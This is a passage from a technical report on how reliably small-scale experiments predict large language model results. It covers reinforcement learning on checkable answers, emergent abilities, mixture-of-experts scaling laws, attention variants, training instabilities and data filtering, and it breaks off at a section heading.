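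The small models may have lost performance because they forgot some of what they knew. Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. The training method also matters. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a similar system from the same year, mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning to avoid a drop in test scores.

In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research limited to small models could lead to wrong conclusions if people naively extrapolate from it. Researchers who studied only small models would have found that training a model to be helpful and harmless makes it less capable, and might have assumed this was true of all models.

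### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Answers in mathematics and programming do not need human judges, because a program can compare a result with the known solution or run code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used such checks to train R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token.

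For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. Each attempt i gets a reward r_i, which is higher if the answer is correct, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in 16 is right and correctness is all that counts, that attempt gets A = 3.9 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward is equal and the question teaches the model nothing about mathematics. (DeepSeek also rewarded the right layout, which a model can learn without solving anything.)

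If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. R1-Zero began with 15.6 percent accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. At that rate, 93 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct one. With 1 percent accuracy, 15 percent of groups would, and with 0.1 percent accuracy, under 2 percent would. A weak model therefore learns slowly or hardly at all from hard questions. A small model can still learn from easier questions, where p is higher, so how capable a model must be to learn this way depends on the questions.

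Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over about 5 million attempts. Accuracy jumped noticeably near the end, at step 8,200, because DeepSeek changed a setting, doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the DeepSeek-R1 work in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly first tried smaller base models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The small models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. If these attempts did come first, DeepSeek had not yet settled on a recipe, so the failures are weak evidence that size was the cause. DeepSeek gives much of the credit to the pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek argues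 that this data enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Other groups soon tried the method on small models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys these replications. The table shows some of the scores it collects, as percentages on the 2024 AIME. Distillation here means fine-tuning a model on solutions written by R1, DeepSeek's finished model.

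| Starting model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | reinforcement learning, by DeepSeek | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | reinforcement learning, best replication (VAPO) | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | distillation from R1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zero) | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 43.3 |
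| MiMo-7B-Base | reinforcement learning (MiMo-7B-RL-Zero) | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distillation from R1 | 55.5 |
| The distilled 7-billion-parameter model | more reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1-Math) | 69.8 |

(The survey gives 71.0 for R1-Zero; the 77.9 is DeepSeek's own figure.)

On the 2024 AIME, replications using the same 32-billion-parameter base model scored between 48.8 and 60.4, compared with DeepSeek's 47.0, so better recipes raised scores by as much as 13 points within months. Xiaomi's MiMo, the best 7-billion-parameter model to use reinforcement learning alone, scored higher than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run. MiMo's advantage over Oat-Zero, the other 7-billion-parameter model, is about as large as VAPO's over DeepSeek, but MiMo and Oat-Zero started from base models with different pretraining data. The test also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points,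 and the scores come from the groups that trained the models.

Some reported gains disappeared on retesting. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examined several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other groups had trained these versions further with reinforcement learning. One group had reported improvements of 10 to 15 percent on three benchmarks, but none were statistically significant in the retest. Two other versions improved modestly on the 2024 AIME but not significantly on the 2025 one, which suggests overfitting. Only one, DeepscaleR, was clearly better across the benchmarks. These results don't show that reinforcement learning fails on small models, because distillation had already taught this one to reason and may have left little to gain.

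### Thresholds that moved

Models of about the same size can respond differently to chain-of-thought prompting, which contradicts the idea that the method needs a fixed number of parameters. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.6 to 29.9 percent for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but only from 5.7 to 8.2 percent for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. The two models differ in training data and training compute, and Wei and colleagues note that model size is often mixed up with such factors.

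Chung and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that instruction tuning on about 1,800 tasks improved T5 models of every size, down to 80 million parameters, and that larger models gained more. The smallest model was a hundredth of the size at which Wei and colleagues had seen harm, and it was tuned on more than 40 times as many tasks. This counts against the idea that a few dozen tasks use up a small model's capacity. But T5 also differs in architecture and pretraining from the model Wei and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

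Written-out reasoning also began to work in smaller models. In 2022, writing out steps made models with about 7 billion parameters worse at school arithmetic. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek later distilled from R1 writes long chains of steps, and it got 92.8 percent on a set of 500 competition math problems. However, it learned to write these steps in training, whereas the older models had only eight examples in a prompt.

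Reinforcement learning stalls on weak models because they have to stumble on a correct solution before they can learn from it. Distillation avoids this problem by training the small model on solutions from a large one. Learning to reason at length this way seems to take far fewer parameters than discovering how to do it by trial and error. Distillation takes little compute if a laboratory can download the large model, but the total is very large if the laboratory has to train that model first.

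The thresholds of 2021 and 2022 therefore depended on particular recipes, like the translation crossover that Sennrich and Zhang moved by retuning. They still misled people working at small scale. A group with an 8-billion-parameter model in 2021 would have correctly found that the published instruction-tuning recipe made the model worse.

### Whether all-or-nothing scores create the jumps

The larger dispute is whether such thresholds exist. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the performance of small models cannot predict it.

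Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. The probability that a model gets each token right tends to rise smoothly with scale, but many tests give credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L.

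Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error per token halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens right | 10-token answers right | 30-token answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 60% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 1 billion | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 100 billion | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 1 trillion | 97.5% | 78% | 47% |

The second column improves by a smaller amount at each step. The last column stays near zero for the first two sizes and then climbs steeply, so it looks as if the ability appears at around 10 billion parameters. On a test of 200 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model would most likely get every one wrong.

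The same effect can make a method that works equally well at every scale appear to work only in large models. Suppose a new training method cuts the error per token by a fifth at every size. On 30-token answers, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5 percent at 1 billion parameters, from 4 to 8 percent at 10 billion, and from 21 to 29 percent at 100 billion. A laboratory that tested it at 1 billion parameters would see almost no effect on the score, even though the error per token fell by the same fraction as in the larger models.

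This argument can explain a threshold but not a reversal. For any L, a higher p gives a higher p^L, so at any given size the method with fewer errors per token also gets more complete answers right. Scoring whole answers can hide a method's advantage in small models but can't turn it into a disadvantage. This rule can fail when scores average over many questions, if a method gains on some and loses on others. Instruction tuning and preference training both lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, so the choice of score is unlikely to be the whole explanation for either. Chain-of-thought prompting also changes the number of tokens the model must get right, because it adds the steps, which is why the invented four-step example does produce a reversal.

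One reply is that people want the complete answer. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and software that almost compiles can't be run. On this view, the smooth measure may be better for forecasting, but users would still notice the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues could accept this, since their claim is about predictability. But someone forecasting from small models alone needs to know in advance which smooth measure will predict the score that matters.

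Another reply, from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), is that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some experiments, models that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one that has learned a task and one that has not. Average performance over many models can then rise gradually with scale while each model jumps. Neither side has shown how common such cases are among the abilities people care about.

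### How reliably loss predicts task scores

A laboratory that distrusts small-scale test scores could measure loss instead and predict the scores from it. Several groups have reported that this works, because models with the same loss tend to get the same scores whatever their size. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often it does. They took the 46 tasks from one such study and looked for a relationship of the form

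y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is the score on a task, x measures the model's error on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, followed it closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

A sudden rise is only one of the five irregular patterns, so the 39 percent does not measure how many tasks lack emergent jumps. The figure also depends on the experiments used. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with a second study and found that three behaved differently there. On a commonsense test, scores rose and fell in one study, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean trend in the other. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the first study showed a trend, but the second did not because its models, which had at most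 1 billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of loss.

That last case matters for small-scale screening. A laboratory that tests only small models of similar quality will often find that scores don't change with loss, and it cannot tell whether the task is hopeless or its models cover too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues blame current practice and think better measurement and fitting may make these predictions dependable.

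Loss is also less useful for judging methods applied after pretraining. Instruction tuning and preference training deliberately move a model away from the text it learned from, so its loss on ordinary text can get worse as the method succeeds. Researchers comparing such methods on small models have to rely on task scores, which they can make more informative by giving credit for partly correct answers and using enough questions to tell a success rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent.

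## Mixture-of-experts and attention variants tested at several sizes, 2021 to 2026

By 2021, most research on language-model design consisted of changes to parts of the transformer. Two of these changes were meant to greatly reduce computation. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, and linear attention avoids comparing every token with every other. Small tests led researchers to underestimate the first and overestimate some versions of the second. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind extrapolated from small models and predicted that the mixture of experts would lose its advantage at very large sizes, but later work contradicted this. Some linear-attention models did well in small tests but later fell short of their developers' expectations.

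### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every parameter helps process every token, and the feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces a feed-forward layer with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a small network, called a router, that picks one or a few experts for each token. With 64 experts and one chosen per token, the layer has 64 times as many parameters but takes about the same number of operations.

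The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters, which must fit in memory, or its active parameters, which process any given token and determine the compute. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, is one such model.

Routers are hard to train because a small change in the router's parameters usually leaves its choice of expert unchanged, so the choice provides no gradient for training. A common solution is to multiply the chosen expert's output by the router's confidence in that expert, which lets training adjust the confidence. Developers also need a rule that spreads tokens evenly, or a few experts may get most of them.

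### The prediction that the advantage would vanish

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison. The models had between 15 million and 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts. They tested three routers: a learned one with strict balancing, one trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule that assigned each token to an expert by its number in the vocabulary.

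Adding experts lowered the loss at every size, but by a smaller percentage in larger models. For a fixed number of active parameters, the loss was roughly proportional to E^(−b), where E is the number of experts. For the best router, b fell from 0.035 at 15 million active parameters to 0.019 at 1.3 billion. With 64 experts, these values give a loss about 14 percent lower than the dense model's at the smaller size and 8 percent lower at the larger.

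Clark and colleagues found that b fell by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in N. By extending that trend to b = 0, they estimated that experts stop helping beyond 937 billion active parameters for the best router, and beyond 85 and 83 billion for the other two.

These cutoffs are very uncertain. The rounded coefficients for the best router are 0.108 for the starting value of b and 0.009 for its fall per tenfold increase, which give a cutoff of 10^(0.108/0.009), or a trillion parameters. With 0.010 instead of 0.009, the cutoff would be 63 billion. Clark and colleagues warn about this sensitivity. They also trained one model with 7 billion active parameters, using the reinforcement-learning router, and it still clearly beat a dense model of the same size.

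"Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models" recommends mixture-of-experts for any model of up to 1.3 billion active parameters, in the hope that its evidence will speed up adoption. All its models were trained on 130 billion tokens, and it expects the cutoff above which experts stop helping to rise with more data. A dense model at the predicted cutoff of 937 billion parameters would get 0.14 tokens per parameter from that dataset, whereas Chinchilla got 20. The prediction therefore concerns a severely undertrained model that no developer would want to build.

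### Smaller experts and longer training

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, dropped two assumptions behind the 2022 prediction. They varied the amount of training data, and they let experts be smaller than the feed-forward layer they replaced. Granularity, G, is the size of that layer divided by the size of an expert. With G = 2, each expert is half the usual size, there are twice as many, and each token goes to two of them, so total and active parameters stay the same.

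Smaller experts allow more combinations. With 64 full-size experts, the router has 64 choices for each token. With 128 half-size experts, it can pick any of 8,128 pairs. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives an example with text on three topics in three languages. A model that sends each token to one expert needs nine experts, one for each combination, while a model that sends each token to two needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

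Krajewski and colleagues trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, c is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. The b here is unrelated to Clark and colleagues' b. Increasing G lowers the loss with diminishing returns, but it also increases the router's computation because there are more experts to choose from. In one test on a GPU, G = 8 reached a given loss sooner than G = 16.

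The best granularity rises with training compute. By the paper's formula, it is 8 for a run of 3 × 10^18 FLOP, 32 for 4 × 10^23 and 64 for 6 × 10^24. A laboratory that chose the expert size in a small run and kept it for a large one would underestimate what a mixture of experts can do.

Krajewski and colleagues estimate that, with the best settings for each compute budget, a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much. Beyond 10^25 FLOP, the factor exceeds 40. Their largest runs used slightly less than 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND formula, counting active parameters, so the first estimate is at the edge of their data and the second is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. The predicted gain doubles over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM almost doubles with each tenfold increase. On these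 estimates, a small experiment would show most of the benefit of a mixture of experts.

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the 2022 cutoff came from the fixed training length, because very large models were undertrained and undertraining hurts dense models less. This is plausible, since Clark and colleagues also expected the cutoff to rise with more data. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws for these models, of which only the 2022 law leaves out the amount of training data.

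But the published coefficients do not reproduce the cutoff. With D set to 130 billion tokens and G to 1, the formula predicts a lower loss for the mixture of experts than for a dense model with the same number of active parameters, at every size. Some of the disagreement must therefore have another cause, perhaps the routers, the settings or the different formulas that the two groups extrapolated beyond their data.

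### Equal parameters, compute and data

Comparisons at equal compute allow a mixture-of-experts model far more total parameters than a dense model. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the mixture of experts still outperforms a dense model with the same total parameters, training compute and training data. This is a harder test because a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. The comparison matters to anyone with limited memory.

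They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, tuning the shape of both the mixture-of-experts and dense designs. At equal compute, the mixture of experts did best with about 20 percent of its parameters active, and at 2 billion parameters it beat the dense model with anywhere from about 15 to 48 percent active. A dense model with 1.8 times the compute did slightly better than the best mixture. Interpolating between the two dense models gives the mixture a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4, far below the 20 in the previous comparison. Most of that larger gain therefore seems to depend on having many more parameters.

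The best mixture needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model to use the same compute. To equalise the data, Li and colleagues trained it with several passes over the dense model's smaller dataset. Repeating the data raised the mixture's loss only a little, and it stayed below the dense model's, but scores on tests of knowledge fell sharply. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 7-billion-parameter mixture scored 32.9 percent with fresh data and 24.6 percent with repeated data. A dense model trained with almost twice the compute scored 31.3 percent.

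Li and colleagues found that the best share of active parameters was the same at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. An earlier study had found that larger models do best with a smaller share, but Li and colleagues think its models, which had up to 30 billion parameters, were undertrained. Their own models covered a narrow range of sizes, with none above 7 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-V3-Base only 5.5 percent of the parameters are active, but its developers did not hold total parameters fixed.

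### Modifications that did not transfer

Researchers propose far more changes to the transformer than developers adopt. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 of these changes in the software Google used for its T5 models. They trained each variant with the same settings as a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, and gave it about as many parameters or operations. They tested the variants on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

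Few variants helped, and most of those that did were minor changes, such as using the activation function SwiGLU in the feed-forward layers, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Others used more parameters or more compute, or had been developed in the same software used for the test. Two mixtures of experts reached losses of 1.785 and 1.758 with about the same number of operations as the baseline, so a test at 223 million parameters was enough to show that this design was promising. SwiGLU also carried over to the work of Li and colleagues, who used it in all their models.

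To check for mistakes in their code, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that many published gains probably depend on details of the original software or task.

Narang and colleagues' most debatable choice was to use fixed hyperparameters. They argue that a useful change should not need special tuning, but the settings came from T5 and so suited the baseline. Sennrich and Zhang's retuning of neural translation shows how much tuning can matter. Narang and colleagues did tune one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only 2 of 25 configurations beat their first attempt. The better one lowered the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182.

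The earlier study used only one model size, so its results could not distinguish useless changes from those that help only in larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer techniques at two larger sizes. They scored 19 modifications in a 1.2-billion-parameter model by average accuracy on 12 tasks, then tested 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters.

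At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications were clearly better than the baseline after a correction for the number of comparisons. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. HybridNorm, which changes where the normalization layers sit, raised it by 0.7 points. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of the three random seeds tried.

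All the candidates that scored better than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and finished training at 3 billion also beat it at 3 billion, but their order changed. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most differences among these candidates were a few tenths of a point, and identical baselines with different seeds varied by up to 0.4 points, so noise alone could have changed the order. A small experiment of this kind can identify good changes but cannot rank them.

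Loss poorly predicted how changes to attention would affect accuracy. Replacing the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights adding up to 1, with a function that treats each score separately raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe for every modification without tuning it for each one, so some may have failed because of unsuitable settings.

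### Rankings that changed with size

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, most of them at four or five sizes from about 15 million parameters up. One was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had developed from the original transformer. The table compares the two transformers on loss and on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks.

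| Parameters (transformer / Evolved) | Loss, transformer | Loss, Evolved | SuperGLUE, transformer | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million / 19 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| 60 million / 79 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| 223 million / 218 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| 738 million / 1.0 billion | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| 2.9 billion / 2.2 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

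The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. Its lead at the smallest size is weak evidence of a crossover, because that model had more parameters and used 8 percent more operations than the model it was compared with. At the largest size it had fewer parameters but used 12 percent more operations, so its worse result is harder to attribute to unequal compute.

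Of the ten designs, the plain transformer improved fastest with compute, although it was not the best at every size. Tay and colleagues suggest that this faster improvement is why most of the largest language models of the time used fairly plain transformers, and they advise against spending a large budget on designs that change attention drastically.

Their slopes can be misleading, however, because each comes from at most a handful of sizes trained for the same number of steps, and one poorly chosen model can distort it. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had less than half the plain transformer's slope. Its loss fell to 1.56 at the second-largest size and then rose to 1.62 at the largest. Tay and colleagues say in a footnote that they scaled the largest model badly and that it does not show what the design can do. The low slope is therefore weak evidence that mixtures of experts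 scale poorly.

### Linear attention at small and large size

Another of the ten designs, the Performer, uses linear attention. In full attention, the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores at once, so the cost has to grow with the square of the text's length. Without the softmax, the output for token t, with query q_t and the keys k_s and values v_s of earlier tokens, can be rearranged:

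Σ (q_t · k_s) v_s = q_t · (Σ k_s v_s)

The sum in brackets is a table of numbers whose size does not depend on the length of the text. Each key is multiplied by its value to fill the table, and practical versions transform the queries and keys first. The network updates the table at each token instead of going back over the whole text, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The drawback is that the memory has a fixed size, as in the LSTM.

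The Performer did worse than the transformer at every size tested and improved less with size. Increasing it from 224 to 739 million parameters lowered its loss by about 3 percent, while a similar increase lowered a transformer's loss by 8 percent. A small test would have shown that the Performer was worse, but newer versions did well enough in small tests that developers built large models on them.

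The Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01 in January 2025, with 456 billion total parameters. Of every eight layers, seven used linear attention and one used full attention. MiniMax-M2, released that October, returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax said its small hybrid models had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but that at larger scale the hybrids were clearly weaker on complex reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

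MiniMax also gave reasons unrelated to accuracy. The software for running linear attention was less mature, which cancelled part of the saving, and the harder tests needed to see the difference took much more compute. MiniMax did not publish a comparison of the two designs at several sizes with everything else equal. M2 has only about half as many total parameters as Text-01, so its size did not force the change. The benchmarks may have hidden the weakness as much as the small models did, since a test that asks for one fact from a long text would not reveal difficulty in combining several facts.

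Other developers have instead adopted linear attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (80 billion total parameters) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (48 billion), both from 2025, use it in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI reported that its design beat full attention in models of the same size. In February 2026 Alibaba used a similar hybrid in Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion total parameters, close to the size of MiniMax-Text-01.

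Alibaba's hybrid models make it unlikely that linear attention always fails at large scale. They keep twice the share of full-attention layers that MiniMax-Text-01 had, and their linear layers use newer update rules that can erase old entries from memory. Either difference could explain why Alibaba kept using linear attention after MiniMax stopped. Developers also consider the cost of running a model on long texts, so the release of a large hybrid model does not prove that it matches full attention on every task.

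### Faults that appear only in large runs

Some designs fail in large runs because the loss suddenly jumps or numbers grow too large for the computer to represent. Developers have reported these failures at settings that had worked in smaller models.

One cause is the growth of attention scores. If a token attends to two others whose scores differ by 2, the softmax gives them weights of 88 and 12 percent. If the difference grows to 20, the second weight falls to about two in a billion, and the layer effectively copies a single token. Training then gets almost no signal about how to adjust the weights, and a small change that reverses the order of two large scores can abruptly change the output.

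A related problem is that the scores the model gives to possible next tokens can drift together towards very large values, where rounding errors become serious. The loss doesn't prevent this, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced both problems, in the attention scores and in the output scores, in small models by raising the learning rate, which pushes the scores up faster. The remedies that developers had used in large models worked equally well in the small ones. Rescaling queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them controls the attention scores, and a small penalty keeps the output scores from drifting. The paper also describes two cases in which an instability could be predicted before it appeared, from how the size of the network's internal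 signals and gradients changed with scale.

A laboratory can therefore look for some large-scale faults in small runs by testing each design at several learning rates, including ones higher than it plans to use. A single test at the best learning rate can miss a fault or undervalue a remedy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, rescaling queries and keys raised average accuracy by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters, which was not significant after their correction. A group that ranked changes by accuracy in stable small runs might drop this one, although it protects larger runs from breaking down.

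The HybridNorm failures might have been detectable in this way too. All three runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked at step 2,000. Zhao and colleagues did not report trying higher learning rates at 1.2 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the smaller model would have failed as well. Since the breakdown came early, a short run at 3 billion parameters would also have exposed it, using a small fraction of the compute of a full run.

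The weakness MiniMax described in its large hybrid models showed only on harder tasks. The models trained successfully and did well on common benchmarks, so raising the learning rate would probably not have revealed the weakness. Small models can do so badly on harder tasks with either kind of attention that any difference between the two can't be measured.

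## Choices of training data, 2022 to 2026

Developers choose training data by screening candidate datasets at small scale, much as they choose a network design. The candidates often come from the same web crawl and differ mainly in what the developer removed, such as near-duplicate pages, spam, or pages that a scoring program rates as low quality. Researchers call a particular choice of sources and filters a data recipe.

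The best data recipe for a small run is often the best for a large one too. The ranking can change when a strict filter leaves so little data that a long run has to repeat it many times. The ranking from small runs can also be wrong if their learning rate is unsuitable, and there may be no usable ranking on tests that small models fail almost completely.

### Easy examples for small datasets, hard ones for large

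Error usually falls slowly as a dataset grows. Going from 3 percent to 2 percent can take ten times as many examples, so the model must learn little from most of the added ones. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied which examples to keep when discarding part of a dataset, a practice called data pruning.

The perceptron case has a mathematical solution. Each example x is a list of N random numbers. A "teacher" with fixed weights T labels it y = +1 if T · x is positive and −1 if it is negative. A "student" perceptron must recover the teacher's rule from P labelled examples. The difficulty depends on P/N, the number of examples per parameter, so scale here means training data relative to model size.

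To sort the examples, a developer briefly trains a probe perceptron with weights J and computes a margin for each one:

m = y · (J · x)

The larger an example's margin, the farther it lies from the boundary between the two classes and the easier it is. The developer keeps a fraction f of the examples and trains a new student on them from scratch.

With few examples per parameter, keeping the hardest ones gave a higher error than choosing at random, and keeping the easiest ones was better. With many examples per parameter, keeping the hardest ones was much better than choosing at random. Hard examples locate the boundary precisely, but they are of little use until the model has learned its rough direction from easy ones.

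The theory also predicts that the student's error falls in inverse proportion to P/N when examples are chosen at random. If the developer instead keeps a fixed fraction of the dataset, choosing the hardest examples, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the same slow rate. For lasting gains, the developer must discard a larger share as the original dataset grows and measure difficulty accurately. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 percent of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

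Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained an 18-layer ResNet on parts of CIFAR-10. They suspect that earlier studies, which recommended keeping hard examples, missed the switch because they started from large datasets. If so, that recommendation was wrong for small datasets.

Sorscher and colleagues tested eight existing measures of how difficult an image is on ImageNet. Most earlier work had used small datasets, and one measure had let researchers discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. On ImageNet, only a few measures let them discard even 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy, and the best of these took a great deal of computation. All the measures removed too many images from some categories, which Sorscher and colleagues had to correct for. ImageNet may be harder to prune because its makers had already removed many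 uninformative images.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) proposes a measure of difficulty that needs fewer resources. It uses a network trained without labels to group similar images, and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group. Using this measure, the researchers could discard 20 percent of the data without loss, well short of the exponential improvement that the theory allows. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the best ones are generally unsuitable when a developer keeps 30 percent of the data or less, where the largest gains should appear.

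### When strict filtering forces a model to repeat its data

Pruning studies often measure how small a dataset can get before accuracy suffers, but developers of large models may have a training budget that exceeds the amount of good data. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs from the web and trained models on between 32 million and 640 million pairs, counting repeats.

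One popular filter keeps only the image-caption pairs that an earlier model judges to match well, about a tenth of the collection. After 128 million pairs seen, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered data had 7.5 percent higher accuracy, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, training on the whole collection was better. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on everything.

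The best strictness for a filter also depended on the amount of training. At 32 million pairs seen, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent worked best and keeping the top 40 percent worked worst. At 640 million, the order was reversed.

Goyal and colleagues describe this with a scaling law in which n is the number of examples seen:

error = a · n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and it is further from zero for better data. They fitted −0.18 for the best tenth of the collection and −0.10 for the worst of the four tenths they tested. Their addition is that the exponent shrinks with each pass through the data. In pass k it is

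b_k = b · (1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

where τ is the number of passes after which the exponent has halved. After the fourth pass, the best tenth was less useful than the worst of the four.

The best filter changes with the length of the run, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer has 100 million examples and can train on the best 10 million, the best 30 million or all of them. Every model has an error of 80 percent after 1 million examples. Error then falls as a power of the number of examples seen, with exponents of −0.20, −0.175 and −0.15 respectively during the first pass through the data. The exponent halves with each further pass. The table gives the error in percent.

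| Examples seen | Best 10 million | Best 30 million | All 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50.5 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| 30 million | 46.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| 100 million | 45.6 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| 200 million | 45.6 | 40.4 | 38.1 |

A laboratory that compared the three at 10 million examples would choose the strictest filter. That filter falls behind the unfiltered data at about 41 million examples, early in its fifth pass, and hardly improves afterwards. The laboratory could also misjudge how much the choice matters, since the strict filter is 6 points better in the short training run and 7.5 points worse in the longest one.

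The crossover in this example comes from repetition, and it would disappear if the pool grew along with the run. With a pool of 1 billion examples of the same quality, the strict filter would leave 100 million. A model that saw each of those once would have an error of 31.8 percent, compared with 40.1 percent without filtering. Goyal and colleagues similarly expect that the reversal in their own result might come much later with a larger collection, partly because an image–caption model learns by comparing pairs with each other, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the collection's size.

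Goyal and colleagues fitted their formula using one pool of 128 million image-text pairs and one batch size, and they say it is unclear whether the fitted exponents would hold for a pool a hundred times larger. But the formula also predicted the errors of models that other researchers had trained on up to 34 billion examples. Repeated data seems to lose value for language models too. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier finding that repeating text more than about four times brings almost no gain compared with new text.

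### Small models that ranked datasets correctly

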